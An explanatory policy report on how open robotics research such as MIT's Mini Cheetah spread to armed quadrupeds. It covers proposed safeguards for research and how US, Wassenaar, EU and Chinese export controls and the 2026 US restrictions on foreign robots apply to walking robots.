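The paper with a score of 2 can be published unchanged. The open package scores 9, which calls for drastic action to reduce or avoid the risk. Its developers could withhold it, release a version with fewer functions or check who requests it. The table is based on the assumption that such checks would lower the likelihood of misuse by one level.

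The published grid is inconsistent at the scores where a decision is hardest. A score of 3 is medium in the grid but low in the key beneath it, and the key puts 6 in both the medium and the high range. For the severe version of the theoretical paper, a journal would either take steps to reduce the risk or possibly do nothing, depending on whether it followed the grid or the key. It would have to settle these boundaries before using the grid.

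A more serious problem is that the grid does not measure how much a release adds to what is already available. If five similar navigation packages are online, withholding a sixth protects almost nobody, yet the sixth still scores 9. Righetti and Boulanin want assessors to weigh the benefits of openness separately, and acknowledge that a company, a university and the people at risk may weigh them differently.

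### Four proposals

Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap has four parts:

- **Education:** Robotics courses would teach the risks of misuse as part of system design, not in a separate ethics class.
- **Incentives:** Funders, journals and conferences would require or reward risk assessments. An award would be the easiest place to start because it needs little agreement.
- **Moderation:** Journals, conferences and preprint servers would screen papers that could cause serious harm, and repositories would control access to the riskiest code and data.
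- **Red lines:** The community would agree on uses that it considers unacceptable and write them into licences or terms of use.

The first two require few resources, and individual teachers or laboratories can start on them on their own. Their effect is uncertain, because a researcher who understands a risk may still decide to publish. Moderation and red lines could stop someone from obtaining or using a design, so the details of how they would work matter more.

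### Would screening have stopped Mini Cheetah?

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that professional bodies such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society and its European counterpart, euRobotics, define levels of risk. Low-risk work would face no extra checks, medium-risk work would face some, and mainstream venues would refuse unacceptable applications. They warn that laboratories, companies or governments might exploit such a system to close off research for their own reasons, and they want clear rules to prevent this.

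They do not specify who would read the papers. Ordinary peer reviewers could spot a program for aiming a gun, but they would often struggle to judge how a better motor might affect a war ten years later. Arms control specialists could help, but there are few of them and many robotics papers. A large conference would probably have to rely on authors to flag their own work, and careless authors would do so less often than conscientious ones.

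Katz's thesis would very likely have passed review. A reviewer in 2018 would have seen a student's motor unit, tested in a backflipping quadruped, a two-legged robot and a pair of force-feedback arms. Military use could have been foreseen. In 2019 Katz imagined throwing the robot through a window to explore a building, which would suit soldiers as well as firefighters. But even if the reviewer had scored both likelihood and severity at 2, the total of 4 would have called for measures to reduce the risk rather than suppression.

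A stricter reviewer might have removed the part numbers and circuit designs. That could have delayed the copies on AliExpress, but probably not by much. The general approach had been public since MIT's papers on the earlier Cheetah, and a competent manufacturer could have worked out the rest by taking one actuator apart. A check at conferences and journals would also have missed the thesis, which was in a university library, and the software, which was on public websites.

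Controlled access would have had a similar weakness, because checking people when they download files cannot reveal what a company's future customers will do with its robots. If MIT had required people to prove their identity and state their purpose, Wang could have truthfully said, when Katz's thesis appeared in 2018, that he ran a young company that made legged robots. The guns were added years later and, as far as anyone has shown, by other people.

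Screening is more likely to work for finished software, such as a package that recognises people and steers a robot towards them. An attacker saves far more work by downloading such a package than by reading about a motor. The package's developers also keep some influence after release, because users want fixes and new versions.

### Licences that forbid military use

A licence could forbid military use of a design or program while leaving it available to everyone else. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that researchers follow companies such as Boston Dynamics in making users agree to such terms. They concede that the legal basis might not be strong enough to hold violators to account, but they see an advantage in terms that apply across national borders.

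The legal basis would be particularly weak for a design like Mini Cheetah. Copyright protects Katz's code and drawings but not the idea of putting a 6:1 gearbox inside a drone motor, so a company that read the thesis and drew its own version would not need his permission. A patent can cover how a device works, but only in countries that have granted one. Applying for a patent also means disclosing the invention.

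There is more to enforce with software, because an army that installs a program usually copies it. But the developers would first have to discover the breach inside a military network, then find a court willing to hear a case against a government. Few university laboratories could afford this, and it would be pointless against a militia.

Such licences would therefore mostly affect organisations that already respect the law, while the Islamic State would ignore them. An arms company in a democracy would probably avoid code with a military ban, because its lawyers would object and its customers might demand proof that it had the right to use everything in the product. A researcher who refuses all military work might accept that result, since the licence at least keeps their own government from using what they wrote, but one whose main fear is terrorism would gain very little.

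A ban would also mean that the project did not count as open source under the usual definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. Many projects accept only code that meets this definition. Open Robotics opposes weaponisation but has kept permissive licences for ROS, which leave armies free to use and adapt it.

### What robotics organisations have adopted

Open-source projects have mostly restricted what their own members do. Open Robotics refuses to give expertise or labour to weapons projects. ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones, boats and ground vehicles, has a code of conduct that asks its developers not to knowingly help anyone weaponise systems that use it. An army can still download either project's software, but it has to use it without help from the people who know the code best. This is an inconvenience for a well-funded army and might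 be a bigger problem for a small armed group.

RAS has one committee on responsible research and innovation and another on standards. Righetti and Boulanin propose work for both, including a register of cases in which people have put robotics research to military or harmful use. They cite no RAS rule that requires authors to assess such risks, and they say the field has no specific regulation and little guidance. The IEEE, the engineering body to which RAS belongs, published general ethical guidance on autonomous systems in 2019.

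The register would be a modest but useful start. The debate now relies on a few well-known examples, and nobody knows how often open research ends up in weapons, or which kind of research does so most often. If the register showed that most cases involved flight software and very few involved papers, there would be little reason to screen thousands of papers a year.

Agreeing on red lines will take longer. Righetti and Boulanin call the robot makers' 2022 letter "very narrow in scope", and governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what to prohibit. Roboticists disagree about military work too. Kuipers is a pacifist, while Arkin has proposed armed robots designed to comply with the law. Roboticists could probably agree to condemn deliberately helping terrorists, but that would not settle whether to supply an army.

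### What closing research would cost

Righetti and Boulanin think that closing research indiscriminately would be "very damaging", and Mini Cheetah gives some idea of what could be lost. Kim's laboratory built ten more of the robots, partly to lend to other groups. *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (Katz, 2019) lists twelve publications about the robot or using it, on subjects including jumping, vision and navigation on rough ground. Some of these groups might have bought another robot, but in 2018 the alternatives were mostly expensive, fragile or too slow for such experiments.

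Secrecy would have hurt small laboratories most, because a university group with a few thousand dollars often cannot pay engineers to redevelop a motor, as a rich company can. Safety research would suffer as well, since it is hard to test a competitor's claims about a robot without access to the machine or its software. Openness also carries security risks. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source program. A similar attack on robot software could give an intruder control of physical machines.

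If the United States alone had closed its research, it might have lost much of this benefit without preventing China from obtaining cheap quadrupeds. Wang was already building legged robots in 2016, and Unitree had component factories nearby that American start-ups lacked. A secret Army programme might have delayed Unitree by a year or two, but it would also have kept the results from the American universities and companies that the alliance was meant to help. American export law reflects some of the same reasoning, since it largely exempts published research but can require a licence for a finished robot.

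## How export controls classify a walking robot

An American company that wants to ship a quadruped abroad usually needs no export licence, because the US control lists have no entry for walking machines. This changes if the robot carries a weapon or certain sensors, if its designers built it for military use, or if the buyer is on a blacklist. Exporters have to work out for themselves whether they need a licence for each model and customer.

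### The order of the checks

1. The exporter starts with the US Munitions List, which the State Department maintains under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Nearly everything on it needs the department's approval before it leaves the country.
2. If the robot is not there, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, maintains. Each entry has a number, such as 2B007, and gives reasons for control. The exporter compares those reasons with a chart of countries to see which destinations need a licence.
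3. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the government's online text, current to August 2026, a product that is subject to Commerce's rules but absent from the list has the designation EAR99. Most consumer goods are in this class, and they can go to most countries without a licence.
4. Whatever the class, the exporter checks who will use the product and for what. The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and agencies that cannot receive some or all American goods without a licence. Other end-use controls concern weapons of mass destruction and military users in certain countries.

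An exporter who is unsure of the first step can ask the State Department for a ruling.

### When a robot is a military vehicle

Category VII of the Munitions List covers ground vehicles, which can include walking robots. Under a note in the eCFR text, a vehicle can be "wheeled, tracked, or multi-pedal", and it can be driven by a person, steered remotely or able to steer itself. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that took effect in September 2025, explains that exporters must assess such machines under Category VII even if the public calls them robots.

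The category includes any ground vehicle that is armed or specially designed as a platform for firing munitions. On a plain reading, a Ghost Robotics quadruped with a rifle on its back belongs there. So does a vehicle that carries certain military systems, such as a target designator. An unarmed scout robot with a military target designator would be on the same list as a robot with a gun. The robot makers' 2022 letter, by contrast, concerns only weapons.

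Other unarmed robots can count as military. If a ground vehicle is specially designed for military applications but does not fit Category VII, it falls under entry 0A606 on the Commerce list, and exporting it to nearly every country except Canada requires a licence.

Much therefore depends on the phrase "specially designed". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, a product meets this test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that an entry describes. The bureau gives the example of a garage door opener, whose coded signal could be used to set off explosives. The opener lacks the long range and advanced coding of real detonating equipment, so it stays outside the entry for such equipment. Similarly, someone could put a gun on an inspection quadruped, but the robot has no feature that a gun needs and a camera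 does not. A frame strengthened to absorb recoil would be such a feature.

Parts and accessories have additional exceptions. A mounting rail that a company developed for an ordinary commercial robot is generally not "specially designed", even if an army later uses the same rail on an armed one. The company may need design records from the time to prove what it developed the rail for.

Gavin Kenneally, the chief executive of Ghost Robotics, said in 2022 that there were no restrictions on shipping his company's robots anywhere. This cannot have been literally true, since the United States restricts almost all exports to countries such as North Korea. It may have been nearly true of an unarmed Vision 60, if the robot counts as a civilian design under this test. The company has supplied the robot for nuclear and earthquake work, which supports a civilian classification, but special forces were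 among its earliest customers.

### The legal definition of a robot

A machine that is neither armed nor military in design moves on to the ordinary entries for robots. Here the legal term is much narrower than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a robot as a "manipulation mechanism" with four characteristics:

- It is multifunctional.
- It can position or orient material, parts, tools or special devices through variable movements in three dimensions.
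- It has at least three servo-devices, which may include stepping motors.
- It has "user-accessible programmability", meaning that the user can reprogram it without mechanical changes.

The definition leaves out mechanisms that a person can only operate by hand or by remote control.

This definition describes a factory arm, but it also easily covers a quadruped with an arm on its back or a humanoid with working hands. It is less clear whether it covers a walking robot without an arm. An exporter could argue that the legs only move the body and don't manipulate anything, while an official could reply that the body itself points a camera. A gun carrier that works only by remote control might not count as a "robot" at all, although it would still be an armed ground vehicle.

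Three entries on the Commerce list cover most robots that meet the definition.

| Entry | Which robots it covers | Reasons for control |
|---|---|---|
| 2B007 | Those specially designed for potentially explosive munitions environments, hardened against more than 5,000 gray of radiation, or specially designed to work above 30,000 metres | National security and anti-terrorism; for some, nuclear non-proliferation |
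| 2B207 | Others specially designed to meet safety standards for handling high explosives | Nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism |
| 2B997 | Others that can use sensor feedback in real time to generate or modify their programs | Anti-terrorism |

None of these entries mentions legs, balance, speed, range or load. A quadruped that uses its cameras to choose where to step probably falls under 2B997 if it meets the legal definition of a robot, and under EAR99 if it does not. The difference is small because the anti-terrorism controls on 2B997 mainly affect a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Either way, the maker can ship it without a licence to most of the world, including many buyers in China.

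Few commercial quadrupeds have the features that trigger 2B007. The radiation threshold of 5,000 gray is about a thousand times the dose that usually kills a person. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories added a radiation sensor to a Ghost Robotics machine, but a sensor does not harden a robot against radiation. A safety certificate for refineries with flammable gas does not meet the wording either, because the entry's safety criterion concerns munitions.

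Bomb-disposal robots are the mobile robots most likely to fall under export controls. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Demilitarization Coding Tables and Figures* (2023), which helps officials classify military property for disposal, records that the agency added entry 2B007 for such robots in 2022. Another entry, 1A006, covers equipment specially designed or modified to dispose of improvised bombs. A civilian quadruped modified for a bomb squad may therefore need a licence for countries where the unmodified robot would not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added a note that exempts equipment accompanying its operator.

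### One quadruped, four orders

Suppose an American company makes a 30 kg quadruped for industrial inspection, with standard mounting rails and a programming interface, and receives four orders from abroad.

A Chilean mining company wants to buy the bare robot. The robot is classified as either 2B997 or EAR99, so the robotics company can ship it without a licence once it has checked the buyer.

If a Brazilian power company wants a thermal camera on its robot, the exporter should classify the camera separately, particularly if the customer can unbolt it. Some thermal cameras that produce no more than nine images a second come under 6A993, a lightly controlled entry, while faster ones can fall under 6A003, which requires a licence for many more destinations. Nine images a second are enough to find an overheated bearing, but a person driving the robot at night would probably want more. If the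 camera falls under 6A003, the exporter may need a licence for it even when the robot doesn't need one.

If a friendly defence ministry asks for a motorised mount that aims a rifle, the company needs State Department approval to export the mount, even separately from the robot. The Munitions List includes gun mounts, stabilisation systems and computers that connect a vehicle to its weapon. If the company redesigns the robot around the mount, the whole machine probably becomes a firing platform. The company could dispute this for a light rifle, because the list's examples include platforms for rockets, mortars and guns above .50 calibre (12.7 mm), but none for ordinary rifles.

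A plain metal plate with bolt holes is harder to classify. Under one paragraph of 0A606, which covers civilian vehicles with added armour, a vehicle is unarmed only if it has no "installed mountings for weapons". This suggests officials would take even a simple mount seriously, but the definition applies only to that paragraph. The gun needs its own classification. Fully automatic firearms are on the Munitions List, semi-automatic rifles are mostly on the Commerce list, and paintball guns like the one MSCHF put on a Spot are EAR99.

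The fourth order is for the same bare robot that the Chilean mine wanted. It comes from Harbin Institute of Technology, one of Unitree's university customers, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2020. This time the seller needs a licence, even if the university wants the robot only for teaching, because the listing covers everything subject to the Commerce Department's export rules, including EAR99 goods. The department reviews these applications with a presumption of denial.

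Only the last of the four orders depends entirely on who the buyer is. The Entity List is therefore the main American control on ordinary quadrupeds, and its effectiveness is limited by how complete the list is and how much the exporter knows about the real buyer.

### Wassenaar, the European Union and China

Many of the American entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, members revise the lists every year by consensus and then put the changes into their own law. Russia is a member, so it can block a new entry. China, where the largest maker of four-legged robots is based, does not belong to the group.

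Wassenaar's dual-use entry for robots has the same triggers as 2B007, but its munitions list deals more directly with weapon mounts. Under category ML6, a civilian ground vehicle becomes military if someone modifies it with components specially designed for military use, such as mountings for weapons. Category ML17 covers robots that are specially designed for military use, built to withstand an electromagnetic pulse, or fitted with hydraulic lines protected against shell fragments. The last criterion would not cover electric quadrupeds, which have no hydraulic lines.

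The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 adopts the Wassenaar dual-use list, including its robot entry. EU member states separately control lists of military goods. Article 4 of the regulation covers products on neither list. It requires a licence if the authorities inform the exporter that an item may be for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

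The regulation defines military end use quite narrowly, as incorporation into items on a military list, or equipment or unfinished products for making or maintaining such items. If an army in an embargoed country plans to mount guns on European quadrupeds, the catch-all probably applies, because the robots will become part of armed vehicles. It less clearly applies to an unarmed robot that the army will use to look inside buildings. Separate sanctions may still prohibit the sale, as many EU measures against Russia do.

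China controls exports of drones more strictly than exports of walking robots. Since September 2023 it has required licences for certain drones and related equipment, including some engines and infrared cameras. It also prohibits the export of unlisted civilian drones if the exporter knows, or should know, that they are for military purposes. These rules do not cover ground robots. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines cover robots for handling high explosives, but those guidelines have little relevance to a Go2.

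China's prohibition on drones would be a significant restriction if it were extended to quadrupeds. The extended rule could have applied to the exporter of the Go1 that a Russian company displayed with a rocket launcher in 2022, if the exporter knew of the plan to arm it. But it would not affect sales to China's own army, because those are not exports.

### A laboratory with foreign students

Export law can apply inside a university even if no robot leaves the building. In the United States, giving a foreign student controlled technology or source code counts as a "deemed export" to the student's country, so an ordinary conversation about robot design could in principle need a licence. Citizens, permanent residents and some refugees are exempt.

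The US Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to most published information, such as papers, theses in open libraries and code on public websites. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, which means work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Ben Katz's thesis on the motor unit behind Mini Cheetah would therefore be outside the rules, however useful it was to Unitree.

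A laboratory can easily overlook the limits of the second exemption. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, but if it can forbid publication of the results, the laboratory loses the exemption. The exemption also does not cover a manufacturer's confidential manual, because the manual did not result from the laboratory's research. It does not cover hardware either, so a student who takes a prototype to a competition abroad is exporting a robot, even if all its code is public.

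For most walking robots, the consequences are mild even without an exemption. The main entry for development technology, 2E001, expressly excludes robots in 2B997 but covers those in 2B007. For many robots in 2B007, the technology controls apply to more countries than the controls on the robots themselves.

Suppose a laboratory develops a radiation-hardened quadruped for a confidential industrial project, and a Chinese student joins the team. The controls cover only the technology "required" to achieve the controlled characteristic. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz with three production techniques but can reach 400 MHz by adding two more, so only those two are "required". For the quadruped, the methods for hardening the electronics against radiation would be controlled,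 but the ordinary walking software would not. The student could work on the robot's gait without a licence but would probably need one to see the details of the hardening.

Weapons work carries more risk because helping a foreign person design, modify or operate an item on the Munitions List requires State Department approval, whether in the United States or abroad. A professor whose team fits a gun turret to a quadruped for the Army should assume that foreign students cannot take part without that approval.

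The Wassenaar and EU lists use a different exemption, for "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily for a practical aim. A study of how animals balance would qualify, but a project to build a mine-rescue robot might not, even if the team plans to publish everything. Published results are in the public domain and exempt anyway, so the difference matters mostly before publication.

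Righetti and Boulanin report that major universities already have compliance teams, but that the guidance is very general, seldom addresses robotics and seems to be little known in the field. This is a problem because a compliance officer usually hears about a project only if a roboticist recognises the issue and asks.

Publishing a design does not always exempt it from export controls. Since 2020, Commerce's rules have covered certain computer files for making firearms, even when they are already online, if the files are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool. A government could write a similar rule for files that turn a commercial robot into a weapon, but a rule covering motors and walking software would be much harder to justify.

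### Proposals to control robots as an emerging technology

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible controls for 14 groups of emerging technologies, including robotics. Congress had passed a law requiring the department to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's robotics examples were micro-robots and micro-drones, swarming, self-assembling robots, molecular robots, robot compilers and "smart dust" (tiny wireless sensors), and it did not mention walking robots.

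New controls on emerging technologies followed in October 2020 but did not cover robots. In 2021 the department put the remaining changes from Wassenaar's 2019 meeting into American law, revising 22 entries but not the one for robots, 2B007. In August 2026 the criteria in that entry were still explosives, radiation and altitude.

There is a reasonable case for updating the controls. An entry that lists the ability to work at 30,000 metres as a reason to control a robot, but not the ability to carry a machine gun upstairs, does not reflect how armies have used robots since 2021. A licence requirement would also give officials a chance to question buyers before delivery.

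A general American control on quadrupeds would probably do little to keep them from foreign armies, because a buyer refused by an American company could order from Unitree instead. The control would mostly burden American firms, which are already smaller than Unitree, and the foreign laboratories and mines that buy from them. It would also be difficult to draft. A control that applied to robots able to carry 10 kg would cover many inspection robots, while a threshold of 100 kg would miss most of the quadrupeds that have been shown with rifles.

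A narrower control is more promising, and the Munitions List already has similar ones. The list covers flight-control systems that let drones swarm, including those that coordinate targeting, and control systems that let uncrewed ships avoid hazards and follow the rules of navigation by themselves. Category VII has no comparable paragraph on swarming or navigation for ground robots. A new paragraph could cover software that lets armed ground robots divide targets among themselves, without controlling the software that helps a single robot climb stairs.

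The State Department took a similarly selective approach in its 2025 rule. It added exoskeletons being developed for the Pentagon, because of the military advantage they provide, unless the contract describes them as being for both civil and military use. It also added some large uncrewed underwater vehicles, with size and performance thresholds meant to exclude machines better suited to science and commerce. The list has other paragraphs for aircraft and ships that the Pentagon pays companies to develop, but none for ground vehicles developed that way. Army funding alone would therefore not have put a quadruped such as Minitaur on the current list.

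The United States could impose export controls without Russia's consent at Wassenaar. The Commerce list has a temporary class for unlisted products that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Its entry for advanced metal 3D printers, 2B910, applies worldwide but has a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. The United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea could agree on similar controls for specialised components or targeting software. These would have less effect on complete quadrupeds, since China already makes them in large numbers.

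Officials could also approach the problem through controls on police equipment. The Commerce list requires licences, on human rights grounds, to export stun guns and less-lethal projectiles to every country except Canada. Its entry for water cannon includes the equipment for operating them remotely. If an American company sold a robot with a stun gun to a foreign police force, the stun gun would need a licence. The same force could generally buy an unarmed quadruped without a licence, even if it planned to use the robot to follow demonstrators.

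### Sales at home, resale and later arming

Export controls do not apply to a sale within one country. An American militia can buy an American quadruped without an export licence, and Unitree can sell to Harbin Institute of Technology without exporting anything. The Entity List would normally affect the Unitree sale only if the robot contained enough controlled American parts or technology to bring it under American rules.

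Resale abroad is different, because American rules still apply to American goods after export. If the Chilean mine sold its quadruped to Harbin, it would need the same licence as the manufacturer. This is an advantage over a sales contract, which binds only the customer who signed it. But the mine could sell the robot to many armies without a licence, because the bare version needs one for so few destinations. Enforcement is also difficult, because American officials are unlikely to hear of a second-hand sale in another country.

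The largest gap concerns robots that buyers arm after delivery. If a foreign army buys bare quadrupeds and mounts its own guns on them, the American company may never have needed a licence at any stage. American law would still apply in some cases:

- If the army uses an American gun mount from the Munitions List, the State Department controls any later transfer of the armed robot to another country.
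- If a foreign-made armed robot contains more than a minimal share of certain American thermal-imaging equipment, Commerce can require a licence for its re-export, even if the camera is one of the slow ones.
- If an American engineer helps the army to arm the robot, that help needs State Department approval.

An army can avoid all three by using its own engineers and parts from elsewhere.

These gaps weaken Ghost Robotics' argument that the State Department can decide which countries buy advanced American technology. The department has that power over a Vision 60 exported with a gun. If an unarmed Vision 60 counts as a civilian design, the State Department does not control its export, and the Commerce Department may not either unless the destination or buyer is restricted. A foreign government could then add a gun itself without any American official having approved an armed robot. An Israeli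 television segment from 2023 suggests that such a modification is possible.

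## The United States restricts foreign-made robots, 2026

Export controls limit where American robots can go, but they do not stop Americans from buying foreign ones. In the summer of 2026, US officials and legislators took three steps against foreign robots, none of which bans arming robots. The Pentagon put Unitree on a list of Chinese military companies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) closed the American market to new foreign-made mobile robots, and the House of Representatives voted to stop the Pentagon from buying Chinese humanoids.

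| | 1260H list | Covered List | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force for Unitree since 8 June 2026 | In force for robots since 28 July 2026 | House approved it on 22 July 2026; still a proposal in mid-October |
| Who faces the restriction | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Anyone who imports, markets or sells robots in the United States | The Pentagon |
| Robots | All of Unitree's | New models of most networked mobile robots | Humanoids |
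| Origin | Chinese companies on the list | Every country except the United States | "Foreign adversaries", including China |
| Private purchase of a Unitree robot | Still legal | Legal if the FCC had already authorised the model | Still legal |

### Unitree as a "Chinese military company"

The 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon judges to be Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 17 parent companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Unitree. It had published a very similar list in February but immediately withdrawn it without explanation, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale.

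The law lets the Pentagon list a company that has ties of ownership, control, affiliation or agency to China's armed forces, its security services or certain other state bodies. A second ground lets it list a company that it identifies as a contributor to the Chinese defence industry through military-civil fusion. The public evidence about Unitree, which the House Select Committee on the CCP had raised in a letter in May 2025, mostly concerns the company's customers and state support, so it fits the second ground better. Neither ground requires a company to make or mount weapons, so Unitree does not answer the charge by saying, as it usually does, that it is a civilian company and that others armed its robots.

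The listing mainly affects Pentagon contracts. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend a contract with Unitree or a company Unitree controls. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy Unitree's products through someone else. Under this rule, an Army laboratory that wanted another Go2 for research could buy one from an independent American dealer until the second date. After that, it could still buy another company's robot with a Unitree motor inside, because the second ban exempts components.

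This is much weaker than a sanction that prohibits Americans from dealing with a company. A warehouse or a university can still buy from Unitree. WilmerHale describes the list as originally a "name and shame" tool, to which Congress has gradually attached consequences. The president must report to Congress within two years on whether companies on the 1260H list belong on a separate Treasury list, which would bar Americans from trading their shares. That could affect Unitree, which was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai that summer.

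### The FCC's definition of a robot

The FCC became involved because robots contain radios. Almost any device that emits radio signals needs the commission's authorisation before a company can import, market or sell it in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get authorisation. The commission, which does not choose what goes on the list, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" on 28 July 2026, a day after a group of officials convened by the White House sent it a determination about robots.

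Steptoe, another law firm, sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all of these tests:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, on command or in response to its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere.

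Any modern quadruped meets these tests, as do humanoids, delivery robots, warehouse robots, and robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers above the weight limit. The definition excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, aircraft, underwater vehicles, medical devices, mobility aids, and robots fixed in place for industrial or medical work. A factory arm bolted to the floor is therefore exempt, but the same arm on a mobile base probably is not.

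A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, a test taken from American procurement law. If a quadruped has $10,000 of parts, including $3,200 of foreign motors and sensors, its domestic share is 68% and it meets the threshold. Steptoe and several other firms say the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, while K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives 70%. The quadruped would fail under either figure.

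Lawyers disagree about whether the cost test always applies. Government purchasing officials generally waive it for products that are commercially available off the shelf. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* both mention this waiver as part of the standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026), a think tank's defence of the measure, replies that the waiver concerns government acquisitions and does not belong in a rule about imports and sales. If the waiver applies, a company could assemble a robot in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell it freely.

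The manufacturer's nationality does not matter. Boston Dynamics belongs to a South Korean carmaker, but a new Spot would count as domestic if it passed the test. ANYbotics, the Swiss company that signed the 2022 letter, would have to seek an exemption for a new quadruped built in Switzerland. Parts from allied countries also count as foreign, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes, although the Pentagon's own purchasing rules give credit for them. Ghost Robotics reduced its dependence on China by replacing its Chinese motors with South Korean ones, but both count as foreign in this calculation.

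### Old models, new models and exemptions

Companies can still import and sell any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep the robots they have. Robots that lacked authorisation on that date are not exempt, even if they were already in a warehouse. Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, reported for the state-run Global Times that Unitree had told investors its main existing products could still be sold in the United States but future models might be shut out.

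The FCC has allowed manufacturers to issue software updates for old models, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the commission first gave for a robot in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

The manufacturer of a new foreign model needs "conditional approval" from the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Applications close on 1 January 2028. A company must disclose its owners, its directors' nationalities, any foreign government support, and the origin of every component and of the software. It must also submit a plan and timetable for manufacturing in the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and floor space, and report its progress every quarter. The Pentagon has set no deadline for its decisions, which are final. Morrison Foerster considers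 approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers. In the other product categories, most successful applicants have been companies from the United States or allied countries.

### The stated risks

The FCC (2026) quotes two reasons that the officials behind the determination gave for restricting foreign robots. They said the robots made American supply chains vulnerable in a way that could harm the economy and national security. They also saw a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure, and so to the safety of Americans. Neither risk depends on anyone arming a robot. The quoted passages come closest to describing physical attack where the officials warn that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots".

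The incidents cited in the determination also concern hacking. K&L Gates lists three:

- In early 2026 a flaw let outsiders reach thousands of household robots, including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes.
- In September 2025 researchers showed an attack, reportedly on Unitree robots, in which the attacker took over one machine and used it to look for others nearby.
- In April 2025 a report described a possible backdoor in foreign quadrupeds, apparently the hidden connection that Makris and Finisterre had found in Unitree's Go1.

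Military strength appears among the motives. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes officials linking a domestic robot industry to "US military dominance". This is a reason to want American robots, possibly armed ones, for the armed forces, and it has little to do with the robot makers' 2022 promise.

The FCC (2026) also states in its fact sheet that the listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of the robots. A city police force, which is not a federal agency, could not buy a new Chinese quadruped from an American dealer, but the FCC's listing would not stop the Army from buying one. The 1260H bans close most of that gap for Unitree's products by June 2027, but they do not apply to Chinese makers that are not on the 1260H list.

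### The GUARD Act and the defence bill

On 22 July 2026 the House passed its version of the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, with the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, as section 163. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, the act would prohibit the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries. It would exempt robots permanently installed in factories and assistive medical devices. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) presented the vote as part of a wider tightening of restrictions on Chinese technology.

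The act's limit to humanoids is odd, because the Chinese robots that soldiers and Marines have so far fitted with guns and rocket launchers were quadrupeds, and the act would not stop the Pentagon from buying them. Cleary Trade Watch expects the act to have little practical effect anyway, because other rules already restrict the Pentagon's purchases.

By mid-October the defence bill existed in two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The GUARD Act would become law only if section 163 survived in a text that both chambers passed and the president signed. A separate bill from November 2025 would stop the whole federal government, not only the Pentagon, from buying AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of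 China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

### American makers and researchers

Some American manufacturers had asked for restrictions. Standard Bots, which makes industrial robots in New York, had argued for them at the White House and in testimony to Congress. Demaitre (2026) reported in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* that the company's chief executive, Evan Beard, welcomed the FCC's decision because "foreign-subsidized robots will not be allowed to unfairly dominate" the American market. Agility Robotics also testified, but asked more generally for a unified national policy on robotics.

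Unitree's robots do cost far less than American ones, as these complaints suggest. Subsidies may explain some of the difference, but larger production runs, cheaper labour and the concentration of parts suppliers around Chinese factories also contribute.

Many researchers depend on those low prices. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that American laboratories and start-ups "overwhelmingly rely" on Unitree humanoids, because no other company sells one with an open development platform. It also reports a backlash from prominent robotics researchers and investors. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that the measure could cut researchers off from future Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist.

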